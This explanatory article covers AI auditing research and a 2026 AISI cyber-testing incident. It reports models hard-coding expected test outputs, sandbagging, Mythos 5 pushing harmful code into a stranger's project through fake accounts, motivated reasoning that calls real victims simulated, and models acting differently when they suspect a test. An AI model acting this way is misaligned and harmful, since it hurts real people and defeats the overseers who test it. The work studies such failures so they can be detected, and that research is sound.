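Internal features led the agent to the answer in a few cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. When it used a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 runs with two of the outside tools.

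The agent could also miss the meaning of the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool altered models' activations, which often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

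So the low ranking of inside tools partly reflects Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The ranking is still useful, because access to the activations does little for an auditor who can't turn a list of features into a hypothesis.

In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only outside access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests one reason results vary so much. It audits models with planted biases and measures how often a model's stated reasoning openly uses the bias when the model chooses the biased answer. Outside-only audits performed better on models whose reasoning did this more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Outside methods therefore seem to do well largely when the model writes down what the auditor is looking for.

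### How a planted objective differs from an unplanned one

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by giving a finished model a small amount of extra training. Julian Minder and colleagues found that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after the extra training inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. A tendency that develops gradually over the whole of training could be more diffuse, and there may be no suitable earlier version of the model to compare against.

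Planted behaviours may be harder to find than unplanned ones in one respect. The models in *AuditBench* were specially trained to conceal them, while an unplanned tendency might be obvious to anyone who asked the right question.

The ground truth is also incomplete. Llama already had quirks before anyone added a new one, so an agent that discovered a real but unplanted problem would fail the test. A high score shows that an auditor can find behaviours like the planted ones, but not how many others the auditor would miss.

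### An incident with no known answer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its tests are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. AISI (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

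The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so there was no known cause to check explanations against. Several explanations fit the original record, but they predict different results if someone reruns the scenario with different information.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the available evidence suggested that the target was part of the exercise | The model stops once it has evidence that the person is real |
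| Inability: the model could not recognise the harm | It fails to recognise the harm even when someone asks directly |
| Disregard: the model recognised a real person and carried on | It continues, and its reasoning accepts that the person is real or ignores the matter |
| Motivated reasoning: the model favoured conclusions that let it continue | It continues, and finds poor reasons to call the person simulated |

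Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents that fit the explanation of an honest mistake better. Anthropic found that the instructions in those incidents had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In AISI's test, the internet access was deliberate.

### Running the incident again with different facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested these explanations by restarting the worst run just before a harmful step. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers edited this summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example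 that the target was outside the authorised scope and that the attack would affect real people. A program without internet access simulated the responses to the model's actions. They ran the scenario 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16.

Järviniemi and colleagues could change the information about the target and leave the rest of the situation almost unchanged. A palaeontologist's closest equivalent is a related species that lacks one feature of the fossil, but such a species usually differs in many other ways too.

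Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. If the added facts had made it stop one time in ten, 25 attacks in a row would happen only about 7 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that an honest mistake is not the complete explanation.

The researchers also questioned the model directly, separately from the task. Once the summary included about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. This largely rules out the possibility that it was unable to recognize the problem. But its answers are only weak evidence about the computation behind the attack, just as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was weak evidence about how it had added. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to judge such cases better in conversation than during long, difficult tasks.

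Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether a real person would come to harm, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they had answered yes. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap.

In a further test, they added a section that told the model outright not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the instruction had far more effect than the 16 facts. The earlier clarifications had already included the fact that the target was out of scope, so a plain prohibition seems to have influenced the model in a way that the reasons for it did not.

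The summary in the replay still listed the attack among the next steps, so some of the model's persistence may have come from following its own plan. The researchers' larger experiment helps address this weakness because it used 100 new scenarios, each beginning with notes about earlier failed attempts at the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
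|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was therefore not a fluke of one transcript. Neither model in the last two rows ever tried to deliver harmful code, but a rate of zero doesn't show why. If their reasoning is a fair guide, Opus 5.5 usually held back because the attack was wrong and GPT-5.5 because it was difficult. Their rates could differ if the obstacles were removed. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since about three quarters of its runs hit the text length limit before finishing.

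### Poor reasons that all support one conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation. They listed 15 arguments that models gave for calling the target simulated, and judged all of them clearly invalid. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's responses, was that the software project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, so its owner must be an AI agent planted by the examiners. But human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so its presence doesn't change the odds that the owner is an AI agent.

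Some of the other arguments were worse. In about a fifth of responses, the model pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although that was the actual year.

Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers saw no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the person was real. They also questioned the model after every turn of 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model answered more often that the target was simulated and gave more bad arguments. A separate model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during these runs. The new evidence pointed away from any link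 between the target and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one.

This pattern is hard to explain as an honest weighing of evidence, but it does not show what purpose the reasoning served. The researchers think the bias probably served to help the model finish the task. However, one of their 16 clarifications was that the attack could not reach the exercise's goal, so a model concerned only with finishing would have had good reason to drop it. Instead, as the attack continued, Mythos 5 answered more often that attacking was useful. It may have favoured whatever it was already doing, or given answers that fitted the growing record of its own attack. An experiment could test for a bias towards finishing by reversing the incentive, using a task that is easier to finish if the person is real. If the model's bad arguments then supported the person being real, the evidence for that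 bias would be much stronger.

In the 100 scenarios, only 40 per cent of Mythos 5's attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the model may have disregarded the possibility of harm or considered it without writing anything down.

Some evidence from inside the model bears on this point, though it predates the incident. Anthropic reported in the document it released with Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. That fits disregard better than an honest mistake. But the evidence concerns other situations, and a model could register that an action breaks the rules while also treating its victim as fictional.

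AISI's study relied on the models' behaviour, reasoning and answers, so it could not check for such a state during the attack. Anthropic analysed the incident itself, although the two organisations shared findings as they worked. They have also given METR the transcripts for a third review.

### Whether newer models behave better or notice the test

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. AISI's researchers think they cannot tell. Only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment. The later models' runs included such reasoning much more often, and in those runs the models generally did not attack.

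Replays are less useful here because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Recognising a test can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because an attack on a target that it treats as fake is uncertain evidence of what it would do to a real one.

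Anthropic uses a model's internals to measure its awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether signs of awareness in the internals connect to a choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

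Researchers could investigate why a model behaves well in a test by suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. If the model then began to attack, its good behaviour had probably depended on recognising the test. If it still refrained, better training would be the more likely explanation. In 2025, Tian Tian Hua and colleagues worked on a related method, steering models that recognise tests to act as if they were in ordinary use. However, the honesty tool in *AuditBench* altered activations and made models confess to faults they did not have, so an attack might likewise be a product of the alteration. Researchers would therefore also need to make alterations of similar size that have nothing to do with tests, and check whether those produced attacks too.
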